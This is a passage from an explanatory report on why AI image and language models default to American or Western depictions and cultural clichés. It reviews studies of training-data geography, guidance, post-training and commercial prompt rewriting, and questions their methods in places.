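All these shares leave out more than half of the data, because no place could be identified for 55.1% of the captions in Re-LAION, 57.6% in DataComp-1B and 58.0% in Google's dataset. A typical caption with no identifiable place is "Kitchen and dining space". In Re-LAION, the proportion of such captions ranged from 12.8% for islands to 87.9% for toilets.

If about 57% of captions name no place, the three leading countries' share of all the pictures is roughly

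0.43 × 48% + 0.57 × x

where x is their share of the pictures without a place name. Nobody knows x. If it were zero, the three countries would supply 21% of all the pictures, and if it were 100%, they would supply 78%. Neither extreme is plausible, but x could easily differ from 48%. An American shop has little reason to tell its American customers that a kitchen is American, while a travel site will nearly always mention that one is Moroccan. If that habit is common, the true American share is higher than the captions suggest.

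Identifying the country from the picture itself is not yet reliable. GeoCLIP, a model that predicts where a photograph was taken, was tested on pictures whose captions named a place. It got the country right for 51% of the mountains but only 20% of the kitchens, and the continent right for only half of the kitchens. Captions also leave out the place most often for indoor scenes.

### Do more pictures mean more variety?

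Re-LAION's pictures of Mexican roads are more varied than its pictures of Norwegian roads, as measured by the Vendi score, which Zhang and colleagues also applied to generated images. The 274 Mexican pictures scored 14.0, and the 715 Norwegian pictures scored 8.8.

Norway is an exception, since countries with more pictures usually have more varied ones too. Across countries, the number of pictures and their variety had an average correlation of 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp-1B. But the comparison covers only countries with more than 100 pictures of an object, so it leaves out the places with the least data. Even Morocco had enough pictures of kitchens to be included, with 144 in Re-LAION's sample compared with 30,818 for the United States.

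A country with a high score for variety isn't always shown favorably. The Mexican road pictures varied more than the Norwegian ones partly because they also showed people and cars, and words about the police and migrants were prominent in their captions. The training data for a model that used these pictures would cover a wider range of scenes for Mexico than for Norway, but that range would include the subjects of foreign news reports about Mexico.

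### Why the United States ranks third in one count

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) searched all the captions they could recover from that dataset for country names. China appeared most often, in the captions of 1,779,961 pictures, followed by France with 1,713,622 and the United States with 1,674,653. The United Kingdom came eleventh, although it is second to the United States in the located captions of Re-LAION.

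The method probably explains much of this. Girrbach and colleagues searched for a country's name, its adjective and common synonyms such as "Holland", but not for cities, states or regions. Their search would miss the house in Ntinda and also a house in Texas. Americans tend to give a city and state without the country, so the search is likely to undercount the United States more than China. It also picks up phrases unrelated to location, such as "French bulldog" or "French doors".

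The paper doesn't discuss why the United States ranks third. The two studies also differ in scope, since one covers every subject and the other only 20 objects. Running Gemini on a sample of the LAION-400M captions would show how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

Among pictures with people in them, the United States leads with 603,457, India follows closely with 601,939, and China drops to fourth. India's high position fits the 2023 rating study, in which only Americans and Indians gave the default pictures an average rating above 3 out of 5. However, some of the images in that study came from DALL·E 2, whose training data are not public.

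### The languages of web text

Language models learn from far more text than image captions provide, and much of it also comes from Common Crawl. Researchers usually describe this text by language, because a web page seldom has a single location. Common Crawl uses a detector that can recognise 160 languages and counts each page under its main language. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column shows the first share divided by the second.

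| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English has by far the most pages, but German and Japanese have more per speaker. Arabic has about a thirteenth as many per speaker as English. The totals depend on whether you count pages or websites. W3Techs, which counts websites, put English at 49.5% of websites and Spanish at 6.0% in August 2026.

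Smaller languages make up very little of Common Crawl's data. In a 2025 crawl, it recorded 0.047% of pages in Albanian and 0.031% in Basque, and its language detector can't recognise Acehnese, a language of Indonesia. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had always leaned towards English and invited speakers of other languages to suggest websites. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) reported that the organisation was still working on this in June.

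Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. In 2026, according to Common Crawl, 29.7% of pages had an address ending that belongs to a European country or region, 8.9% an Asian one, 3.0% a South American one and 0.6% an African one. North America had only 1.6%, because most American sites use .com or another general ending. The endings .com and .net alone cover 45% of pages, which could come from any country. The United States probably supplies the most material, but its pages, like its captions, are the least likely to be labelled with their country.

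Developers filter the crawl, add other sources such as books and computer code, and can train a model on some texts more often than others. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to find text resembling sources it considered good, such as Wikipedia. Hong and colleagues cite a study which found that this filter favored writing from larger, richer and more urban schools.

Ready-made datasets are also more heavily English than the crawl. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models, English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the total volume, and multilingual datasets that include English make up another 29.8%. Spanish-only and Arabic-only datasets account for 0.2% each.

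### Data that outsiders cannot count

The image counts cover public datasets, but the most widely used systems rely on private ones. Basu and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to such systems, and name OpenAI's DALL·E and Google's Imagen as examples. Even the public datasets depend partly on private data, because the filter uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs it never released. Hong and colleagues suspect that the filter favours pairs that resemble CLIP's training data, but nobody can test this without those pairs.

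We likewise can't infer from Common Crawl's language shares how much Spanish or Arabic text a particular commercial model learned from, let alone how much of its English came from Lagos or Delhi. If developers of private image datasets also start with English captions from the web, their data probably have a similar geographic bias. Licensed photo libraries could increase or reduce that bias, depending on which countries their photographers work in.

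## How far does the training data explain the bias?

The English captions used to train many image models over-represent the United States, and so do the pictures those models produce by default. This correlation doesn't prove that the captions cause the bias, because countries with many captioned pictures may also have many AI developers, users and raters, who could push a model in the same direction. Researchers can get better evidence through tracing, which means searching for the training documents behind a particular output. The best evidence comes from retraining, where researchers change the data, train a new model in the same way and see how its output differs.

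Girrbach and colleagues labelled the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in the pictures of LAION-400M and counted how often men and women appeared with captions naming particular categories of people. These counts correlated with gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models, and a linear formula based on them predicted 60–70% of it. National bias may be harder to predict this way because gender is visible in most pictures of people, but more than half of captions give no place.

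### Retraining models that recognise images

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep only English captions in *No Filter*. They trained SigLIP models, which, like CLIP, learn to match images with captions and do not generate images. Some models learned only from English pairs, some from pairs in all languages, and some from the same worldwide pairs with captions machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and the team trained three models on each dataset to check that the differences weren't due to chance. The table shows their average accuracy in percent.

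| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.84 | 46.18 | 49.46 |
| Household items in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.52 | 48.82 | 49.96 |
| Common objects in six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.82 | 92.00 | 92.84 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.30 | 69.09 | 69.96 |
| ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western photographs | 70.36 | 66.81 | 68.23 |

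The English-only models tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower. More than half of the improvement on landmarks came from translating the captions. The test used English names, so a model trained on untranslated captions may have recognised a building without knowing its English name.

The language filter therefore causes part of the bias in these models, but how much depends on the test. On Dollar Street, the English-only models recognised 29.9% of items from the poorest homes and 62.4% of those from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data the gap was 27.4 points, so removing the filter closed only about a sixth of it. Other imbalances in web pictures could explain some of the rest. Models trained first on English-only data still did worse on the cultural tests after further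 training on worldwide data.

In the table, better results worldwide come with a lower ImageNet score. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) improved both in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*. They translated the captions of 128 million web pictures into English, used an automatic filter to keep the best-matching pairs, and trained CLIP models on them from scratch. Compared with filtering the original captions, this raised accuracy from 31.6% to 32.9% on ImageNet and from 68.8% to 70.9% in the GeoDE region with the lowest accuracy.

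The gain came from different pictures getting through the filter, not from having every caption in English. In a further experiment, the team kept the pictures selected by their original captions and then translated those captions, and accuracy in the worst region fell to 66.8%. Filtering the original captions had favoured English, as Hong and colleagues also found, but when the team translated the captions before filtering, most of the surviving pairs came from other languages.

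The two studies may disagree about ImageNet because Pouget and colleagues hardly filtered their worldwide data for quality, and because Nguyen and Wallingford's team had far fewer English pairs. The team's English-only dataset contained 16 million pairs, compared with 25.6 million in the translated one. A developer with billions of English pairs would have less to gain on ImageNet from adding other languages.

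Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, kept data in all languages and increased the number of unique image-text pairs from 10 billion to 100 billion, using the same amount of computation. One model's accuracy at guessing where Dollar Street photos were taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The team concludes that more data improves results on cultural tests but hardly changes them on Western ones. For their largest model, this holds mainly for guessing locations, where error rates fell by 2.6 to 5.4 percentage points. Error rates for recognising objects and landmarks from around the world fell by 0.1 to 1.3 points, about the same as the 0.7-point drop on ImageNet.

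Wang and Alabdulmohsin's team found that the type of data still mattered with 100 billion image-text pairs. The CLIP filter removed a disproportionate amount of cultural content. Raising the share of seven rare languages, including Swahili and Telugu, to 1% each improved results on cultural tests with little loss elsewhere.

An image generator trained on English captions lacks the same pictures, so it would probably have trouble with the same landmarks. But recognition tests can't show how often a generator will draw each kind of house. A model may recognise a Japanese apartment block and still draw an old wooden house nearly every time.

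### Variety lost after data collection

Basu and colleagues compared pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.3 with real pictures from its training data. They used only training pictures with short captions, because their prompts were also short. The real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones by the Vendi score, which fits their finding that the generated pictures covered almost none of the range of the real ones.

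The model's output was less varied than its training pictures. If the model had reproduced those pictures in their original proportions, the two sets would have been about equally varied, so a lack of variety in the data can't explain the whole problem. Automatic prompt rewriting, a separate cause in commercial systems, can't be responsible here because the team gave the model its prompts directly.

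The model tends to draw close-ups, which probably inflates the ratio of 2.7. The ratio is also an average over all countries, so it doesn't show that the model reduces variety more for some countries than for others. The evidence for that comes from looking at examples. The generated Indian cars were old and dilapidated, although the training pictures of Indian cars varied widely, and the team saw much less of a contrast for American cars.

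### How guidance can favour national markers

One possible cause of the lost variety is guidance, a technique that makes a diffusion model's pictures fit the prompt more closely. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. The software then exaggerates the difference between them, and a number called w sets by how much. In an idealised form, guidance changes the probability of a picture x for a prompt c to

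p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x) × p(c | x)^w

Here p(x) is how common that kind of picture is overall, and p(c | x) is the probability that such a picture belongs with the prompt. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. At w = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and pictures appear in the same proportions as in the training data. A higher w favours pictures that are easily recognised as what the prompt asks for.

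Take an invented training set in which ordinary streets make up 16% of all pictures, and 5% of those streets are in Mexico. Streets full of national markers, such as flags and sombreros, make up only 0.25% of the pictures, but 80% of them are in Mexico. A user asks for a street in Mexico:

| | Ordinary streets | Streets full of markers | Share full of markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.008 | 0.0025 × 0.8 = 0.002 | 20% |
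| w = 2 | 0.16 × 0.05² = 0.0004 | 0.0025 × 0.8² = 0.0016 | 80% |
| w = 3 | 0.16 × 0.05³ = 0.00002 | 0.0025 × 0.8³ = 0.00128 | 98% |

Each increase of w by 1 multiplies the odds of a street full of markers by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. In this example, one in five Mexican streets in the training data is full of markers, compared with four in five of those generated at w = 2. An auditor who checked only the dataset would find nothing wrong.

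The percentages illustrate a tendency and don't predict what a real model will draw, because real systems apply guidance separately at each noise level and the result only approximates this formula. Researchers could measure the effect by generating pictures from the same prompts at several values of w. Guidance also explains clichés about named countries better than it explains the American default. With the prompt "a house", it favours images that look most clearly like a house, and these need not be American.

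### Tracing text to its source

Researchers can trace a language model's output if its developers publish the training text, as they did for OLMo-7B. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had this model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, she probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. For each item, they then searched for documents that mentioned it near the culture's name and discussed that culture prominently. This gave a score:

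contribution = (documents that link the item to the culture) / (all documents that contain the item)

The team considered the link between an item and a culture memorised if that culture's score for the item was far above those of the others, as with miso soup and Japan. They treated an item as generic if the model produced it for at least half of the cultures, as with chicken or jeans.

Of the different foods in the answers, 46% had a memorised link to some culture, but such links accounted for few of the answers. On average, memorised links made up 4.1% of food answers and generic items 79.2%. For clothing, the shares were 0.8% and 91.1%. The share of memorised links varied widely by culture. For food, it was 42.2% for Mexico and zero for Trinidad.

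How often a culture appears in the training text explains part of the bias. Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised foods (a correlation of 0.67) and garments (0.54). Nearly all the generic garments appeared at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones. The model also tended to assign items from frequently mentioned cultures to other cultures. For example, it had memorised the kimono as Japanese but also produced it for South Koreans.

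The method may exaggerate these correlations, since a culture that appears in many documents has more chances to be linked with any item. Finding documents that match an answer also doesn't prove that the model would answer differently without them.

Li and Goel's team regard generic answers as undesirable because they reveal nothing about the culture. But a generic answer to a question about likely clothing will often be right, since a Japanese neighbour may well be wearing a shirt. OLMo's generic answers are almost the opposite of the traditional dress in image models' pictures. The team sampled OLMo's answers without guidance, so the contrast is consistent with the idea that guidance adds national markers to pictures. But the models and tasks differ in so many other ways that the contrast is only suggestive.

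In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) trained language models on six mixtures of text. They wrote 544 pairs of Indonesian sentences in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it, for example by calling Sundanese people friendly in one and stiff in the other. They then checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. In Indonesian, text from Common Crawl led to more bias than Wikipedia or news articles, and adding text in local languages generally increased bias. These results show that the kind of text matters as well as the amount, but the experiment concerns groups within Indonesia and does not test whether models are biased towards the West.

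### When a common name is harder to recognise

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models don't do best on the Arab names they have seen most often, so the rarity of Arab culture in training data can't be the only reason they do badly on it. They gave models short texts in Arabic and in English translation and asked them to pick out the place, dish or other item mentioned. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 95.6% of Western places but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, it found 99.9% of Western places and 98.6% of Arab ones. For food and religious sites, the gap in Arabic was less than one point.

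Naous and Xu compared accuracy with how often each item appears in a large collection of web text, which stood in for the models' unpublished training data. Models had trouble with some very rare items, as expected, but accuracy also dropped for items that appear more than a million times. Many of these items have names that are also ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped". Western names written in Arabic letters rarely have a second meaning. Among the most frequent Arab places, the largest models found barely 70% of those whose names had a second meaning, while most models found nearly 90% of the others.

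Words from other languages that use Arabic script add to the confusion. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is also the Farsi word for "weight". The way models split text into tokens also contributes. A common word usually becomes a single token, whether it names a village or means something else, and models did worst on place names stored as single tokens. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic.

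More Arabic text alone would therefore not remove this bias, although larger models did better. Confusion over names may also explain part of the apparent preference for Western items in the earlier Arabic fill-in-the-blank test, but it doesn't explain why models described characters with Arab names as poor.

### An American default inside the model

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) looked for a default country inside three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They used 9,261 everyday situations, such as a host in Indonesia deciding whether to open a gift straight away, based on descriptions of customs in 75 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched local custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points.

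The lead may be somewhat inflated because the descriptions come from the Cultural Atlas, a website of the Australian broadcaster SBS. The site may focus on foreign customs that would surprise Australians.

The team also examined each model's internal state, a long list of numbers that the model has computed just before it begins its answer. They compared the state with and without the country's name in the prompt:

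shift = (size of the change in the state) / (size of the state without the country)

In all three models, naming the United States caused the smallest shift. The larger a country's average shift, the more naming it in the prompt improved the advice (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). Both results make sense if the models default to something close to American customs when the prompt names no country. Qwen is Chinese, so this default isn't limited to American models. Familiar names might also shift the state less simply because they are familiar, but that would not so easily explain the link with better advice, which remained when the team left out the English-speaking countries (0.40 to 0.59).

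A model can give a wrong answer even when its training data contained the right one. In a sample of 400 situations, Llama's advice matched local custom 58.8% of the time when the prompt named the country, but only 18.0% when the prompt also stated the opposite custom as fact. When researchers blocked the model from using the false statement while it answered, the figure rose to 58.0%, which shows that the model still had the correct information but had followed the prompt instead.

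The team also reports that models are much better at choosing the right behaviour from two options than at recommending it in their own words. With the country named, they chose correctly 76% to 87% of the time but gave matching advice only 58% to 75% of the time. Lucky guesses may explain much of this difference. A model that knew the answer in 51% of cases and guessed in the rest would get about 76% right. On the same assumption, the three models would have known the answer in 51%, 67% and 75% of cases, close to their scores of 58%, 63% and 75% for free advice.

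### Do human ratings add to the lean?

The internal default could come from web text or from the later stages of training, when developers turn a base model into a chatbot. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models before and after these stages, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. The figures show how much closer Llama 2's answers were to Americans' than to those of people in three other countries, in percentage points:

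| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chat models showed similar trends. There was no significant change relative to Germany and Australia, so the models moved towards Western opinion generally, not just American opinion.

This fits the idea that American raters pass on their opinions, but the comparison can't confirm it. Developers usually tune a base model first on example answers, then on preferences between answers. Of the four chat models in the study, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, and Meta did not release the version between the two stages, so the effect of those preferences can't be isolated. The other three learned from GPT-4's preferences and shifted in the same direction. Either GPT-4 passed on its own raters' views, or the example answers caused most of the shift.

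Other evidence points to the example answers as a source of the bias. Ryan and colleagues had models guess the secret word in transcripts of a game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Training one model on example answers raised its accuracy by 29.3 points for Americans, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Subsequent preference tuning had much less effect. *Value Drifts* (2025) likewise found that standard preference tuning had little effect on the values a model had acquired from example answers.

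Biased ratings may also have no effect on subjects that the tuning doesn't cover. Ryan and colleagues tested Starling's reward model, which predicts how highly an answer will be rated, on 554 Reddit questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). But the chatbot tuned with this reward model did not adopt that ranking and stayed close to its base model's. The reward model had learned from GPT-4's judgements, so this isn't a direct test of human ratings either.

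Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mix of opinions in the tuning data. They took survey questions on which two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers, and built 11 datasets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in tuning, the models exaggerated the majority's share. If 70% of the examples gave the Democrats' answer, a model typically gave that answer more than 70% of the time. The effect was weaker on other questions, and it mostly disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

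Training a one-sided model on a balanced set of example answers brought it back to the middle, but training it on a balanced set of preferences with direct preference optimisation, a common method, left it almost as one-sided as before. Recruiting raters from many countries may therefore not remove a lean that the example answers have already created. Liu and Xu's team did not test differences between countries, though, and the results may be different for national opinions than for those of American political parties.

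Preferences can also pass from one model to another. Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, and Liu and Xu's team found that the small model took on the larger one's preferences even when the training examples included no explicit opinion questions. This may be relevant to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), in which all 20 models tested, including Chinese ones, answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The Chinese models leaned American only slightly less than the others. The researchers mention OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on answers from GPT models, but they did not test whether this caused the lean.

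*Whose Norms?* found that tuning made Llama more likely to put personal preference before social custom but had the opposite effect on Mistral and DeepSeek. Both changes could come from tuning a model to be agreeable, since a polite answer can follow either the user's wishes or local etiquette.

Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that the training data explain the Western lean in survey answers, because AceGPT-7B, though tuned on Arabic text, did not move towards Arab values even on a generous reading of its answers. They attribute the lean more to the survey, which asked ten questions in English, than to the data. But one model is weak evidence. AceGPT models start from Meta's Llama, so the Arabic text was added to a model that had already learned from a great deal of other text.

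A fairer test would compare models trained from scratch on text from different regions. *MAPLE* (2026) shows that this is feasible on a small scale. It trained 33 language models, some on documents from one continent and others on a mixture from four, with the same amount of text for each. The models were designed to study questions whose answers depend on location, but the same approach could be used to test values.

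## What does automatic prompt rewriting add?

An open model such as Stable Diffusion works from the words the user types. Commercial systems often add a step called prompt revision, in which a language model expands the user's prompt before the image model receives it. In an example from Urman and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT Image rewrote "a lawyer in Finland" as a lawyer in a dark suit in front of "snow-dusted buildings and a subtle Finnish flag motif". An image model that follows the revised prompt will draw the snow and the flag, though the user asked for neither.

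The chance of getting a particular picture therefore depends on two models:

P(image | prompt) = Σ_r P(r | prompt) × P(image | r)

The sum covers every rewritten text r that the language model might produce. The first factor describes the language model, and the second describes the image model. A cliché in the picture can come from either model, so researchers who look only at pictures can't tell which one to fix.

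### Why developers rewrite prompts

Developers rewrite prompts mainly because of how they now train image models. Betker, Goh and colleagues describe this training for DALL·E 3 in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. Captions from the web leave out most of what a picture shows, and some are about something else. The caption of one bathtub picture was mostly an advert for a plumbing shop. The team trained a captioning model to write long descriptions that include the background, colours and style, and used it on every picture in the training set. For the bathtub picture, it described a wooden accent wall, three pendant lights and a potted plant. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on 95% long descriptions and 5% original captions.

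A model trained this way works best with prompts that resemble its captions, but people type short ones like "a house", so the team had GPT-4 lengthen them. Under the team's published instructions, GPT-4 should write 15 to 80 words and make short prompts "extremely detailed and descriptive". In one example given to GPT-4, "a man holding a sword" becomes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest. The instructions don't specify where a scene should be set, so the setting is left to GPT-4.

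Longer prompts raised the share of DALL·E 3 pictures that an automatic judge marked as correct from 70.4% to 81.0% on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts. DALL·E 2 gained only about three points and Stable Diffusion XL only about four. The judge checked whether a picture showed what the user had asked for, not whether it was plausible for a country.

This kind of training may also encourage national markers. The long captions describe visible things, and "in Finland" is not visible. A language model rewriting a prompt for a Finnish lawyer has to turn the country into objects, and snow and flags are the easy choices. Betker and colleagues don't discuss countries, so this is only a possible explanation.

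Developers also use prompt rewriting to enforce their policies. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, made branded objects generic and varied its descriptions of people. The company warned that rewriting could change the meaning of a prompt and "potentially carry inherent biases".

### What users can see of it

Developers who used DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface could not turn the rewriting off, as OpenAI acknowledges in *What’s new with DALL·E-3?*. In the forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, an OpenAI employee suggested working around this by beginning the prompt with an instruction to add no detail, but the rewriting model may not follow that instruction.

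The interface returned the rewritten prompt. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives an example in which rewriting added the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier to "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". Rewriting can therefore add landmarks to American places too, although landmarks are to be expected in a skyline.

Google gave developers more control. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that rewriting was on by default for Imagen 4 but that developers could turn it off with one setting. The system returned the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Urman and colleagues' statement that users typically cannot disable or see rewriting is therefore too strong for developers using Imagen, though it may well be true of people using a consumer app. Urman's team had also planned to test an xAI system, but around March 2026 xAI stopped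 returning rewritten prompts.

### Scoring the rewritten text

Urman and colleagues built WORLDVIEW, a benchmark based on 280 short descriptions of everyday subjects, such as "a couple", "a family" or "an opposition politician". They turned each description into 31 prompts that each name a place and are written in a language paired with it, plus one English prompt that names no country, for a total of 8,960 prompts. They sent these to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026, and collected both the images and the rewritten prompts.

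Their first score measures markedness:

markedness = 1 − cos(rewritten prompt with country, rewritten prompt without country)

The cosine compares the embeddings of the two texts. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the rewritten version of "a lawyer" has the embedding (1, 0), the American version has (0.8, 0.6) and the Finnish version has (0.6, 0.8). Their cosines with the first text are 0.8 and 0.6, so markedness is 0.2 for the United States and 0.4 for Finland.

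The second score measures flattening. The team first looked for words that are common in one country's rewritten prompts and rare in those of others, after removing the names of countries, cities and some landmarks. It then calculated

flattening = (term prevalence + term spread) / 2

Term prevalence is the share of a country's vocabulary that is distinctive in this sense. Term spread is the share of its prompts that contain any of its ten most distinctive words. If 18% of the words in one country's prompts are distinctive, and 90% of the prompts contain at least one of the top ten, the score is the average of the two, (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54.

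Spread matches the usual meaning of flattening, but prevalence is harder to justify. A country with a prevalence of 0.60 and a spread of 0.40 would score 0.50, almost as high as the example above, even though its rewritten prompts use a rich local vocabulary and use it only where it fits. The two components are more informative separately than averaged.

### Snow, chalets and pyramids

The United States was the least marked country in all three systems, scoring between 0.21 and 0.31. The United Kingdom came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finland with Finnish prompts scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa scored almost as high. Given two pairings of country and prompt language, two systems agreed on which was more marked about four times in five.

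Even the lowest scores don't measure the effect of the word "American" alone, because a language model rarely rewrites a prompt the same way twice. Google Cloud's documentation gives two versions of one prompt about a raccoon in formal clothes, which differ in the suit, background and mood. Comparing two rewrites of each prompt without a country would show how much of the 0.21 to 0.31 is chance variation.

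DALL·E 3's policy on describing people may also affect its ranking. The model rewrote "a family" as an East Asian mother, a white father and three children who are Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. A rewritten prompt for a Finnish family without this mix would count as more marked, even if it contained no cliché.

The order was different for flattening. The Swiss and Finnish pairings scored highest, up to 0.55 for Finland with Swedish prompts in GPT Image. Only 15% to 22% of the vocabulary for these Swiss and Nordic pairings was distinctive, but words from the list of the ten most distinctive appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. "Snow", "chalet" and a word for the Alps are on the Swiss lists in every system and all three Swiss languages. Imagen's lists for French- and Italian-speaking Switzerland also include "lederhosen", which are mainly Bavarian and Austrian. The United States,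 Germany and Romania had the lowest average flattening scores.

Egypt and Mexico show why a flattening score can't replace reading the words. Some Arabic-speaking countries had only moderate flattening scores, yet "pyramid" tops Egypt's list in all three systems. DALL·E 3 turned "a person doing sports in Egypt" into someone running along the Nile in light sportswear, with the pyramids behind. The clothes are practical, unlike those in many of the pictures Alsudais collected, but the pyramids are a cliché. For Mexico, "tacos" appears in all three top-ten lists, while "sombrero" and "mariachi" appear in two.

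The team removed "Eiffel" and "Kremlin" from its word lists as names but kept "pyramid" and "sphinx", so a pyramid in every Egyptian prompt would raise Egypt's score, but an Eiffel Tower in every French prompt would not raise France's. The team also decided which words were stereotypes without asking people from each country. Some of those judgements would probably be contested. Many Moroccans, for example, might consider the silk kaftan that Imagen added to "a person dressed for a party in Morocco" exactly right.

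### Is it the country or the language?

Prompts that named a country were mostly in that country's language, while prompts without a country were always in English. A high markedness score for Finland could therefore come partly from the prompt being in Finnish. The main scores combine the effects of language and country name, but other results in the same study help to separate them.

Germany was the third least marked country although its prompts were in German. Australia and India were more marked even when their prompts were in English, so language alone can't explain the order. India's prompts were in both English and Hindi, and for DALL·E 3 and Imagen, nine of the ten most distinctive words are the same in both languages, including "kurta", "rickshaw" and "marigold". Word choice in these two systems seems to depend on the country.

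For GPT Image the overlap is only six words out of ten. The team used other models to translate its non-English texts into English, which may have introduced errors. For example, one of GPT Image's distinctive words for Cameroon is the crude, colonial-sounding "loincloth", which probably came from the translation rather than from GPT Image. The prompts were in French, and French speakers in Cameroon use *pagne* for the printed cotton cloth of everyday dresses, but dictionaries also translate the word as "loincloth". The same list includes "wax", the usual name for such prints, which suggests that the original text described this cloth.

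### Testing whether the rewriting changes the pictures

Heavily marked texts tended to go with heavily marked pictures, but that alone doesn't show that the rewriting caused the clichés, because an image model might draw snow in Finland even without a rewritten prompt. In the commercial systems, between 33% and 46% of the distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures were also distinctive in the rewritten prompts.

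To isolate the effect of rewriting, Urman and colleagues used two open models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning (a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL) and FLUX.2 dev. They gave each model the original prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and then GPT Image's rewritten versions. Another model described the pictures in words, and the team compared the descriptions. Because each comparison used the same image model, any difference between the pictures from the original and rewritten prompts must come from the text.

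All these prompts were in English because Holtermann and colleagues had found that the language of a prompt alone can change a picture. The table shows the percentage of descriptions containing certain words. "Union" comes from the Union Jack and "decker" from double-decker buses. The software probably produced "opus" by reducing "opera", from the Sydney Opera House, to its Latin singular.

| Country and word | SDXL, original | SDXL, rewritten | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten |
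|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: union | 2.2 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 40.1 |
| UK: decker | 1.1 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 16.1 |
| Australia: desert | 1.5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Australia: opus | 1.1 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 11.0 |

Results from FLUX.2 are good evidence that rewriting adds national markers. Flags appeared in about one in nine British pictures made from the original prompts and two in five made from the rewritten ones. Both sets of prompts named the United Kingdom, so the name alone did not produce the extra flags.

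The team also reports that average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. The separate results for each country show where the increase came from:

| Country | SDXL, original | SDXL, rewritten | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
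| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The United Kingdom accounts for about half of the average increase for SDXL and four fifths of it for FLUX.2. Some of the scores are above 1, which is impossible for the average of two shares. The scores here must be sums of prevalence and spread, so they can't be compared with the earlier 0.55 for Finland, which is an average.

A large part of each score is noise, because the score counts any distinctive word, cultural or not. FLUX.2's words for the original American prompts include "casket", "drone" and "gymnasium", and the team found no cultural markers among them. So although 0.75 is most of 0.86, the scores don't show that most flattening comes from the image model.

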